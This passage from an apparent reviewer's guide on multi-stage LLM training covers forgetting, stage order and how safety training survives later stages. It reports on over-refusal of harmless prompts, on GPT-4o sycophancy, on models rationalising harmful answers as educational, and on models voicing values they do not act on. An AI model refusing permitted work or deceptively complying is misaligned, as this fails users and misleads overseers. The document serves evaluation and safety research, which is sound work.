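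Merging can have a large effect. Chang and colleagues merged five specialists with equal weights and no further training. Across 19 benchmarks, the base model averaged 58.1 and the merged model 67.6, while using the best specialist in each domain would give 70.9. Merging therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap before distillation began. The specialists' rewards had already influenced the student through its starting weights, so a reviewer who looked only at the distillation stage would greatly overestimate its contribution.

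The same experiments show that a selection effect can fade. Chang and colleagues also searched for better merging weights and kept the combination that scored highest on the full benchmark suite. It began almost a point ahead of the equal-weight merge, but after 50 steps of distillation both averaged 69.8. This result covers only benchmark averages, and selection effects on other traits might last longer.

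The decision to release a model is also a form of selection. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. User approval therefore influenced the model both as a reward in training and as a reason to release it.

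To check for selection effects, the reviewer should ask for every candidate checkpoint the developer could have chosen and measure the trait in each. The difference in the trait between the chosen checkpoint and the candidate average estimates how much selection changed it. If the rejected checkpoints no longer exist, the reviewer can still use their scores to find out how many candidates there were and which tests the developer used to choose between them.

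## Whether the order of stages changes the result

The chained formula predicts that two stages that each maximise a reward under a KL penalty should produce the same model in either order, but that moving SFT from before a reward stage to after it should change the result. The cleanest test would be to train copies of one checkpoint in both orders on the same data. Most of the evidence comes from a simpler experiment, in which researchers add one more stage to a trained model and measure how much worse it performs on other tasks. This forgetting shows how the last stage affects what the model learned in earlier ones.

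### What a final round of SFT costs

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RL as the last stage for four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or solving Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on mathematics, two safety datasets and the other two tasks. In SFT, the models learned to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In RL, the models wrote their own answers and got a reward of 1 for each correct one.

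The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. The gain is the improvement on the trained task, and the loss is the average drop across the other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
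| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL lost 3.4 points in one case and almost nothing in the other five. SFT lost more in every case, though a developer who cared mainly about instruction following might accept Qwen's 5.6-point loss for the larger gain.

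Before the extra training, Llama 8B won 41.6 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, the test of chat quality. It won none after SFT on Countdown, but 42.0 per cent after RL on the same puzzles. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so the SFT model had probably begun to treat every request as a number puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining, or a carefully chosen prompt, restored lost abilities, so a behaviour that disappears from the test scores may still be in the weights.

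How much a model forgets depends on the learning rate. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then fell short on the new task even with more passes over the data. A comparison at a single learning rate could therefore mislead. To address this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and earlier tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As the new skill improved, scores on earlier tasks barely moved with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop in earlier scores.

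Developers can reduce this loss by repeating earlier data. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron-Cascade* with two SFT stages. The second repeated the general-domain data and added longer reasoning, tool use and software engineering. In the ledger, two SFT rows that share data should count as less sensitive to order than two that share none.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method, and settled on the average KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

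$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A reviewer can compute this using only the new stage's prompts and the checkpoints from before and after that stage, without knowing everything the model could do earlier.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in detail on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different models could reach a perfect score. The network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike. In the language models the figure was 71 per cent.

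They then worked out which correct labels would move the digit network least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. So whether the loss is called SFT or RL matters less than the distribution the model is trained toward, as the chained formula also implies.

Their theory explains why RL tends to stay close. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no KL penalty. Among all the models that always earn the reward, the one closest to the starting model keeps its odds among the correct answers and drops the rest:

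$$\pi^\dagger(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,R(y')}$$

When B and C are both correct in the earlier example, this is the same split of 0.67 and 0.33 that a tiny positive $\beta$ gives. SFT on demonstrations that always chose C would produce a model that is just as correct but much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, reaches the closest solution under idealised conditions. One condition is that mixtures of allowed models are also allowed, which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

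The prediction about order extends to stages with $\beta=0$, where the exponential formula breaks down. Training on two pass-or-fail rewards in a row gives $\pi_0 R_1 R_2$, rescaled, which is the same in either order. If one reward accepts A and B and the other accepts B and C, the model ends with B either way. The argument fails when no answer passes both tests, because the stages then conflict and the later one probably determines the result.

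### Fresh answers protect more than the penalty does

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL and saw little change in forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an algorithm that is older and simpler than GRPO and does not compare answers within a group. Models trained with REINFORCE learned much less than those trained with GRPO on some tasks. They also forgot little, with the main exception of Llama trained on instructions, which forgot 7.7 points.

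What remained was the source of the answers. RL trains on answers that the current model has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues separated this from RL's other distinguishing feature, which is that it pushes wrong answers down. They compared four methods on the science questions:

- GRPO, with fresh answers and a push against wrong ones
- a version of REINFORCE with fresh answers and no such push
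- SFT, with neither
- SimPO, a relative of DPO, with a push against wrong answers that came from another model

The two methods that trained on fresh answers from the model itself preserved its old skills. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This is a reason for caution with public preference data, because a preference stage does not protect old skills as RL does if another model wrote the answers being compared.

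Chen and colleagues asked each model for five answers to every prompt, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. In the ideal case, this method targets the solution closest to the starting model, so the models should forget very little, yet they forgot a great deal. On the instruction task, Llama 1B moved 52.4 units of KL divergence from its starting point, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. Probably the target was fine but training failed to reach it. Five samples represent a distribution poorly, and after two passes a model can fit those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

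SFT on answers the model generated anew at the start of every pass caused little or no forgetting and reached about the same score as SFT on the larger Llama's answers. The ledger should therefore record how old the answers were when the model trained on them, as well as their source, because "SFT on the model's own outputs" could mean training on new or older answers.

KL divergence predicts the loss on other tasks less reliably than the digit experiment suggests. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, which as a straight-line fit explains only about 27 per cent of the variation. For Qwen 1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the larger Llama's answers moved the model three times as far as SFT on its own answers (9.2 against 3.0), yet the model lost less (11.9 points against 14.0). The 27 per cent pools different tasks and models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71 per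 cent. Still, in every case they list, GRPO moved the model much less than either kind of SFT, and the model lost much less. A reviewer can use the divergence to decide which stages to test first, but not as a substitute for testing them.

RL can also cause forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, in which one peak stood for existing knowledge and another for the new task. RL moved the second peak and left the first almost intact, unless the target was far enough away. When the model began with a single peak, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. The researchers argue that real language models are more like the case with several peaks.

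Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) report a harsher example in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, where they ran GRPO for 400 steps on Qwen 2.5 7B without any SFT beforehand. The model's mathematics scores rose a little, but its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 33.9 to 15.2. GPQA has four options per question, so the final score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. Chen, Shenfeld and their colleagues all started from instruction-tuned models, so their finding that RL does little harm to existing abilities may not carry over to a model that has not yet learned how to answer.

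### Whether larger weight changes are to blame

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*: SFT overwrites what RL learned because it changes the weights much more. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 46,000 mathematics problems. After one pass, SFT had changed the weights much more than RL had in every layer.

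They also found that RL's weight changes were easier to disrupt than SFT's. Undoing a random half of each model's changes lowered the RL model's average score from 35.5 to 29.9 and the SFT model's from 29.3 to 28.4.

Yuan and colleagues list a learning rate for SFT ten times that for RL. Their optimiser, AdamW, takes steps roughly as large as the learning rate, so this alone could account for much of the difference. They acknowledge that the conclusion might be reversed if RL made the larger updates. They also did not run RL followed by SFT as a plain sequence. They cite the SRFT paper for the claim that this order does serious harm. SRFT is a method that combines the two in a single stage.

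Yuan and colleagues' remedy is better evidence. They alternated RL and SFT, and during SFT they froze the half of the model's parameters that RL had changed most. For the smaller model, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 34.0 to 38.4. Restricting SFT to the tokens where the model was most uncertain, which also shrinks the changes in most layers, instead raised it to 39.2, and using both methods gave 40.0. Limiting SFT clearly helped, but it isn't clear that protecting RL's parameters was the reason. Freezing also reduces overfitting, and they did not compare it with freezing an equal number of random parameters during the alternating training.

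Other results are evidence against the size of the weight change as the cause of forgetting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that three measures of that size explained between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, much less than KL divergence did. Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each one. Restoring the strengths from before the model began to forget made almost no difference. Restoring some of the directions recovered part of the lost ability in Llama but had little effect in Qwen. A reviewer with both checkpoints could compute the distance between their weights in minutes, but it would be a poor basis for ranking the stages by how much they erased.

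### How much a later RL stage restores

Many developers run SFT and then RL, so a reviewer needs to know whether RL repairs the damage. Jin and colleagues tested this with SFT on worked reasoning from the public Open-R1 dataset, followed by RL on mathematics. They measured abilities outside mathematics at the checkpoint with the best average, at the end of SFT, and after RL. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B:

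| Benchmark | Best checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

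On average, RL won back 85 per cent of what SFT had lost. But that average obscures a nine-point loss on IFEval, which RL did almost nothing to repair, because the model ended more than four points above its best checkpoint on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. If gains above the old level are excluded, RL recovered about half of the loss. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the recovery was only 36 per cent even by the plain average. The reviewer should therefore ask for results on each benchmark, especially if the model must follow instructions exactly.

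Jin and colleagues conclude that performance on unfamiliar tasks peaks early in SFT, and that later RL restores it but usually doesn't exceed the peak. On these benchmarks, the "best checkpoint" scores match those of the model before any SFT, so SFT lowered the average from the start. The early peak is clearer in their card game, where the model must make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test for unfamiliar tasks. Llama's score on this version was highest at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its score on the original rules kept rising.

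RL runs started from many different SFT checkpoints also show how much the handover point matters. Qwen scored 14.1 per cent on the changed rules at both checkpoint 800 and checkpoint 1500. RL from checkpoint 800 raised the score to 19.7 per cent, while RL from checkpoint 1500 lowered it to 7.7 per cent. With 234 test hands, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the test scores before RL would have expected both runs to change the score in the same direction.

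Jin and colleagues think RL needs a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from. This fits GRPO, in which a group of answers that are all right or all wrong has no effect. For Llama, they estimate that RL helped when the model was already solving between 40 and 80 per cent of hands under the original rules. For Qwen, RL made performance on the changed rules worse at every checkpoint they tested, even though those checkpoints solved 61 to 68 per cent, well within that range. So there may be a range of accuracy in which it is good to start RL, but a reviewer can't assume what it is.

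### Swapping one reward stage for another

The main evidence on the order of reward stages comes from NVIDIA's two Cascade models. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron-Cascade* first with RLHF, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. It reports that later stages "rarely degrade" the scores from earlier ones and may even raise them, which it attributes to RL's resistance to forgetting.

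NVIDIA gives several reasons for training in separate stages, one after another. It put RLHF first because RLHF made answers better and less wordy, which also helped with reasoning. In an earlier project, mathematics training had also improved code scores, and the later code training had not harmed mathematics scores. Checking a mathematical answer is much faster than running code, so a stage that contains only mathematics doesn't have to wait for the slower tests. Separate stages also let the company choose the answer length and learning rate for each subject. These are good reasons for the developer, but they don't show that this order produces the best model.

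The results are consistent with little forgetting. The finished 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than its SFT version by 12.6 points on ArenaHard, a benchmark of human preferences, 12.1 points on IFEval, and 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. However, a net gain can include a loss at some stage. If RLHF had added 16 points on ArenaHard and later stages had lowered the score by 3.4, the net gain would still be 12.6.

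For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA moved instruction-following training to the front and RLHF to a later position. Instruction training still lowered preference scores, but RLHF barely harmed instruction following. Yang and colleagues conclude that no order is best for every model.

Order matters only if a stage's effect depends on what came before, and this asymmetry alone doesn't show that. Suppose instruction training raises the instruction score by 10 points and lowers the preference score by 4, while RLHF raises the preference score by 8 and lowers the instruction score by 1. If these effects add up, the model gains 9 points on instructions and 4 on preferences in either order. But RLHF might instead bring the preference score to about 80 wherever it started. Running it last would then recover the points lost in instruction training, while running it first would leave the score at about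 76. NVIDIA's new order makes sense in this second case. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer needs each stage's effect measured from two different starting points.

The Cascade results don't test the commuting argument directly either, because NVIDIA's stages mostly used different prompts. They measure how much training on one kind of prompt affects behavior on another. The calculation for GRPO with a KL penalty, in which the last stage dominated, applies to rewards that conflict on the same prompt, so both findings could be correct for their own cases.

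SocialRL (August 2026) is closer to a direct test, since researchers trained on the same six environments in different orders. A random order scored 0.584 and a deliberately bad one 0.562, a gap of under 4 per cent of the score. A reviewer should compare a difference that small with the spread between repeated runs in the same order before relying on it.

### Early or late exposure to reasoning

A developer can introduce worked reasoning during pretraining, midtraining or SFT, and can start RL before or after the model has seen it. If RL starts too early, the model may produce few correct answers to reward. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers will contain a correct one about 1.6 per cent of the time, so if RL starts at this point, nearly all groups will give the model nothing to learn from. If exposure to similar problems first raises the success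 rate to one in 50, about 28 per cent of groups will contain a correct answer, roughly 17 times as many.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) compared the contributions of pretraining, midtraining and RL under controlled conditions in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. On the hardest tasks outside the training distribution, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent. The result supports giving the model relevant material before RL. But the comparison was between training with and without midtraining, so a reviewer can't infer from it what would happen if the developer used the same material after RL.

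The card-game results suggest that more SFT before RL isn't always better. With too little SFT, the model had few successes to learn from during RL, and with too much, it overfit to the original rules so strongly that RL made its performance worse. A ledger that lists both cases as "SFT, then RL" would omit this difference, so the reviewer needs the number of SFT steps and the checkpoint from which RL started.

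### Which changes to treat as material

A developer may reorder stages between versions of a model and describe the training as otherwise unchanged. The reviewer then has to decide whether the objective reconstructed for the earlier version still applies.

| Change | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's answers moves from before RL to after it | Yes | SFT as the last stage caused large losses on other tasks |
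| SFT on the model's own answers moves after RL | Yes if the answers are old; test if they are fresh | Fresh answers caused much less forgetting |
| RL starts from an earlier or later SFT checkpoint | Yes | The same RL helped from one checkpoint and did harm from another |
| Reasoning data moves from before RL to after it | Yes | RL needs some successes to learn from |
| Two reward stages with compatible aims swap places | Usually not, but check each benchmark | NVIDIA reports little forgetting |
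| Two reward stages that pull against each other swap places | Yes | The later one may undo part of the earlier one |

The rewards for instruction following and human preference belong in the last row, as do a reward for short answers and one for thorough answers. To find such pairs, the reviewer can score the same set of answers with both rewards and look for a negative correlation. The learning rate and number of steps should stay the same when stages change places. If they don't, the reviewer should treat the new version as a different recipe, not just a new order.

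The most useful checkpoints to request are those from just before and after any SFT stage that follows RL, because the largest losses are likely to occur there. The next most useful are the checkpoint from which RL started and two or three earlier ones from the same SFT run, which show whether the model had already begun to lose other abilities. If two reward stages conflict, the reviewer needs the checkpoints from before and after each. For each before-and-after pair, the developer should report scores on every benchmark that an earlier stage was meant to improve, and the KL divergence on the new stage's prompts.

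If the order of two stages, A and B, remains in doubt, the developer can run both orders on a smaller model. For each benchmark $k$, with score $s_k$, the effect of order is

$$O_k = s_k(A\to B) - s_k(B\to A)$$

The developer should also repeat one of the orders with a different random seed. If $O_k$ is no larger than the difference between the two runs of that order, the test has detected no effect of order on that benchmark. A small model may behave differently from the released one, so a clear effect is a reason to ask for the same test at full size.

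For Nemotron-Cascade 2, the request would start with the checkpoints before and after on-policy distillation, then those before and after RLHF. Training on the student's own answers should protect unrelated abilities, but the mathematics teacher predates the first two RL stages. NVIDIA's instruction-following scores for these checkpoints would show how much of the training from those two stages remained when RLHF began.

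## Where safety training sits and how much of it survives

In Nemotron-Cascade 2, RLHF is the last stage for which NVIDIA describes any safety data, and the ledger has four more rows after it. To judge whether the finished model will refuse a dangerous request, a reviewer has to find out which stages included safety training and how much of its effect remains after the later stages.

### The places where safety enters

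Developers can start by filtering or rewriting the pretraining text. In one experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI systems, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead used harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which the assistant declines a request. The documents may give the filter's rules, the share of text it removed and what replaced it.

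A reviewer can't tell what a model is unable to do from what was filtered out of its training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built a synthetic medical world in which the only statements that counted as harmful were those that start from a dangerous outcome and name the drug that causes it. After they removed all of these and did some harmless fine-tuning, harmful requests still succeeded 43 per cent of the time, because the model could work out the answers from ordinary statements about side effects. Removing the statements about side effects as well brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

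In midtraining, developers can add documents about how the assistant should behave, such as articles that discuss its constitution (a written statement of the values the developer wants it to have). Midtraining uses the pretraining loss, so these documents will appear only in the data column of the ledger.

Most readers expect to find safety training in SFT. Tice and colleagues used the Olmo 3 recipe, in which 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, or 7 per cent, concern safety. The reviewer should read a sample of these conversations as well as checking the count, because the form of the answers matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both together. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests, whether the safety set had 256 examples or 2,048.

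The same recipe has 26,000 safety pairs among its 270,000 preference pairs, or nearly 10 per cent. The count doesn't show what the model learns from them, which depends on the two answers in each pair. If one answer refuses and the other complies, the model learns whether to refuse, but if both refuse, it learns only how to word the refusal.

During reinforcement learning, a developer can write safety rules into the reward or have another model judge answers against a policy. The reviewer needs the rules or the judge's instructions, the share of prompts they apply to, and their weight against the other rewards. The reviewer also needs to know how the reward treats harmless prompts. If refusing a harmful request earns a point and refusing a harmless one carries no penalty, a model that refuses everything gets the maximum safety score.

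Safety training can also be part of a general RL mix, where it is easy to miss. Nemotron-Cascade 2's RLHF data includes a synthetic safety blend, but Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA do not give its share. The grader scores answers for helpfulness, and a reviewer can't tell from their report alone how it ranks a good refusal against a helpful answer to a dangerous question.

### Why safety terms are easy to overestimate

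A safety stage may cover very few prompts. The ledger for Nemotron-Cascade 2 lists 4,000 safety examples for SFT. RLHF used fewer than 4,000 prompts in total (about 30 steps of 128), and only some of them came from the safety blend. Some of the effect may spread to other prompts, as it did with the goblins, but the reviewer has to measure how much.

Safety and helpfulness also conflict on the same prompts. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse a borderline request or answer it. A safety stage with $\beta=0.5$ rewards refusal one point more than the full answer, which multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A helpfulness stage with $\beta=0.1$ then rewards the full answer half a point more than refusal, which divides those odds by $e^5$, or about 148. The final probability of refusal is about 5 per cent, even though the reward difference in the safety stage was twice as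 large.

Other terms in the reward can affect refusals by accident. A refusal is often the shortest answer in its group, so the length adjustment in NVIDIA's RLHF stage could favour it by as much as one point over the longest answer. This might help the model refuse dangerous prompts but also lead it to refuse harmless ones.

The later stages may contain no safety data. Yang and colleagues describe none for long-context RL, code RL or either part of software RL. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, code, knowledge, chat quality, instruction following, long documents, agent tasks and multilingual ability, but not the refusal of harmful requests, so the published scores would not show whether the later stages weakened the model's refusals.

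### What later training removes

Sam and colleagues cite 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training and that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer.

The second finding helps to explain the first. Let $a$ be the probability that the model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, and let $h$ be the probability that it gives a harmful answer if it doesn't. The overall rate of harmful answers is then

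$$P(\text{harmful}) = (1-a)\,h$$

Suppose safety training raises $a$ from 0.10 to 0.99 but leaves $h$ at 0.9. Harmful answers fall from 81 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If a later mathematics stage lowers $a$ to 0.70, they rise to 27 per cent. If the safety training had also reduced $h$ to 0.1, the same mathematics stage would have raised them to only 3 per cent. A refusal test right after safety training could hardly distinguish the two models.

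Newer work confirms that safety training is fragile. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) attributes this to the safety stage's small datasets and limited training, which often change the weights only modestly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained several 3-billion-parameter assistants that complied with about 2 per cent of the harmful requests in one test. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the assistants complied with 20 to 60 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, the rate stayed at about 2 per cent. A small amount of safety data in a later stage can therefore make a big difference, and its absence should count as a finding.

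Reasoning data seems to damage safety more than the questions and answers that come with it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares mathematics training with and without long worked reasoning, using matched questions and answers, and finds that safety fell much further with the reasoning. After that training, models often justified answering a harmful request, for example by claiming that the purpose was educational, and then answered it. This pattern appeared in 67 per cent of responses, compared with 31 per cent after training without the reasoning and 6 per cent for the base model.

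Reasoning training can also make a model refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) finds that SFT on reasoning made answers more toxic. Yet the models also refused about three-quarters of the questions in two question-answering tests and got almost none right, so a higher refusal rate is weak evidence of a safer model.

The evidence on RLVR is less consistent. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that SFT made models significantly more harmful than they were before training, while RLVR made almost no difference. That fits the evidence that RL causes less forgetting. But Jin and colleagues saw a safety score collapse when RLVR was used without prior SFT, and Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models with 1 billion parameters lost refusals even when RL trained them only to compute greatest common divisors. A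 reviewer therefore can't assume that a stage is safe just because it uses RLVR.

Preference optimisation can weaken refusals too. Lu and colleagues trained their models with the same SFT, which included refusals, and then with DPO on a general preference dataset. During DPO, the refusal rate of a model whose last pretraining data was ordinary web text fell by 32.2 percentage points, and by 51.9 points on one set of unsafe prompts.

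### Early safety data against late

Because late safety training is fragile, researchers have tried putting safety data into pretraining. Reconstructing the composite objective requires knowing whether the same data works better there than at the end of training.

Sam and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data, made up of rewritten pages and refusals, at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent or not at all. All four models then had the same assistant training and a round of fine-tuning on school mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the model that started at 20 per cent was safest after the mathematics. With a method that discards continuations the model itself is likely to flag as harmful, starting from the beginning worked best. Models that started earlier were also trained on more safety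 data, so timing and quantity changed together, but the safest model wasn't always the one trained on the most.

Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The documents show AI systems behaving well when they face high-stakes decisions. When they made up about 1 per cent of the tokens throughout pretraining and midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 45 per cent without them. After SFT and DPO, that model's rate was 13.2 per cent. The rate was 15.2 per cent for a model trained on them only in a final billion tokens, with about a tenth as much synthetic data. This difference is small and comes from single training runs, neither of which included RLVR.

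Minder and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because both of their models learned from the same added text. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and the other only in midtraining. Both then went through the same SFT. On moral dilemmas that training had never targeted, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. Late reflections barely affected these choices. In a smaller pair of models, the gap was only about 4 points, so a small-scale test could miss the effect.

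The two sets of results may differ because Tice and colleagues wrote documents about scenarios that also appeared in most of their test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues tested on unfamiliar dilemmas. Data added late in training may be enough for the situations it describes, while broader values may need earlier and wider exposure.

In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the late model matched or slightly beat the early one at resisting attempts to get harmful answers. Chemistry training removed much of that resistance from both models, though the early model kept its lead on values. Lu and colleagues replaced the web text in the final 500 million tokens of pretraining with safety text. The model refused no more often after SFT, but its refusal rate fell by 24.0 points during DPO instead of 32.2. The same safety text did not protect the model when it came earlier.

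That protection depended on how much training came before the safety text. The 500 million tokens were about 1 per cent of the training up to that point. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to a checkpoint that had already seen about 4 trillion tokens, the effect was close to zero. Commercial models are closer to the second case, so their developers would probably need much more safety text for a comparable effect.

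### How far midtraining can be trusted

Some developers have adopted the approach. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if their midtraining documents described different specifications. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in tests very different from the training material. Training on prompts similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment.

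A reviewer also needs to know whether such gains survive RL. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic started RL runs from several versions of a small Claude model, and the better-aligned versions kept their lead throughout. But these runs trained the models to be harmless. As a commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* points out, this doesn't show that the gains would survive RL aimed at something else, such as coding. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies had not tested whether the effects persist through the reasoning training that frontier models receive.

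Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give the strongest reason for doubt. They trained models to dispatch fictional trading ships, using 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when doing so costs money. They then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 per cent.

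Both versions could still describe the charter and endorsed it equally often in conversation, so a reviewer who asked them about their values would have found no difference.

The effect also depended on the training method. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance with the charter by 34 percentage points over a control when SFT came next, but by only 8 when RL without written reasoning came next. The documents also had limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning left out. Even when the fine-tuning examples followed the charter throughout, the larger model obeyed two such rules only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the charter documents.

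These experiments are harsher than most real training in one respect, because the 164 examples contradicted the midtraining on the exact task being tested. Models that had learned to seek profit were also swayed by a few examples favouring the charter, so the result wasn't specific to good values. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of the large companies. Still, helpfulness data could easily contain a few hundred examples that conflict with a written policy. The reviewer should search the later stages for such examples, even if the developer describes those stages as unrelated to safety.

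### What safety training costs

Safety data can lower a model's other scores, though the effect varies. Tice and colleagues found that adding the synthetic documents reduced the average over seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell further, from 85 to 74 per cent, when the documents were included throughout pretraining. Sam and colleagues found no clear drop. Their model with safety data from the start averaged 37.2 per cent, against 36.1 for the one with none.

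The choice of data also affects how much capability a model loses during safety SFT. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that reasoning models kept their scores after training on the safety dataset STAR-1, while two other datasets lowered their results on hard mathematics. In the same comparison, a model trained for safety with RL was safer in nearly every category than one trained on STAR-1.

Wrongful refusals are another drawback, which capability benchmarks rarely detect. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM, an openly available model with extensive safety pretraining, refused 33 per cent of harmless prompts. When they fine-tuned its base model themselves, the rate fell to 17 per cent, but attacks succeeded more often. More safety data can sometimes avoid this trade-off. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that increasing a safety set from 500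 to 3,000 examples made wrongful refusals almost negligible without making the model less safe, perhaps because the model saw a wider range of harmful and harmless requests.

### Measuring safety at every stage boundary

To find out which stages changed the model's safety, the reviewer should run the same tests on the checkpoints before and after each one. Lu and colleagues call the drop in refusals during a stage refusal erosion. If $R_k$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses after stage $k$, then

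$$E_k = R_{k-1} - R_k$$

The reviewer should calculate the same difference for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the two results together give a better idea of the cause.

| Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | What to check first in that stage's row |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Rewards or example answers that favour complying, and missing safety data |
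| Fall | Rise | SFT on long reasoning, or a change in answer format |
| Rise | Rise | Safety data without harmless look-alikes, and rewards for short answers |
| Rise | Fall | Safety data that covers both kinds of request |

Refusals should not be the only measure of safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that the refusal rate and the rate of successful attacks can't be calculated from each other. A model might neither refuse nor give any useful help. The reviewer should have a separate grader judge whether each answer is harmful, and should also check the refusal detector. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching the start of each answer for ten standard phrases, and a trained classifier agreed in at least 97 per cent of cases. Phrase matching could do much worse on a model that explains its reasons for refusing without apologising.

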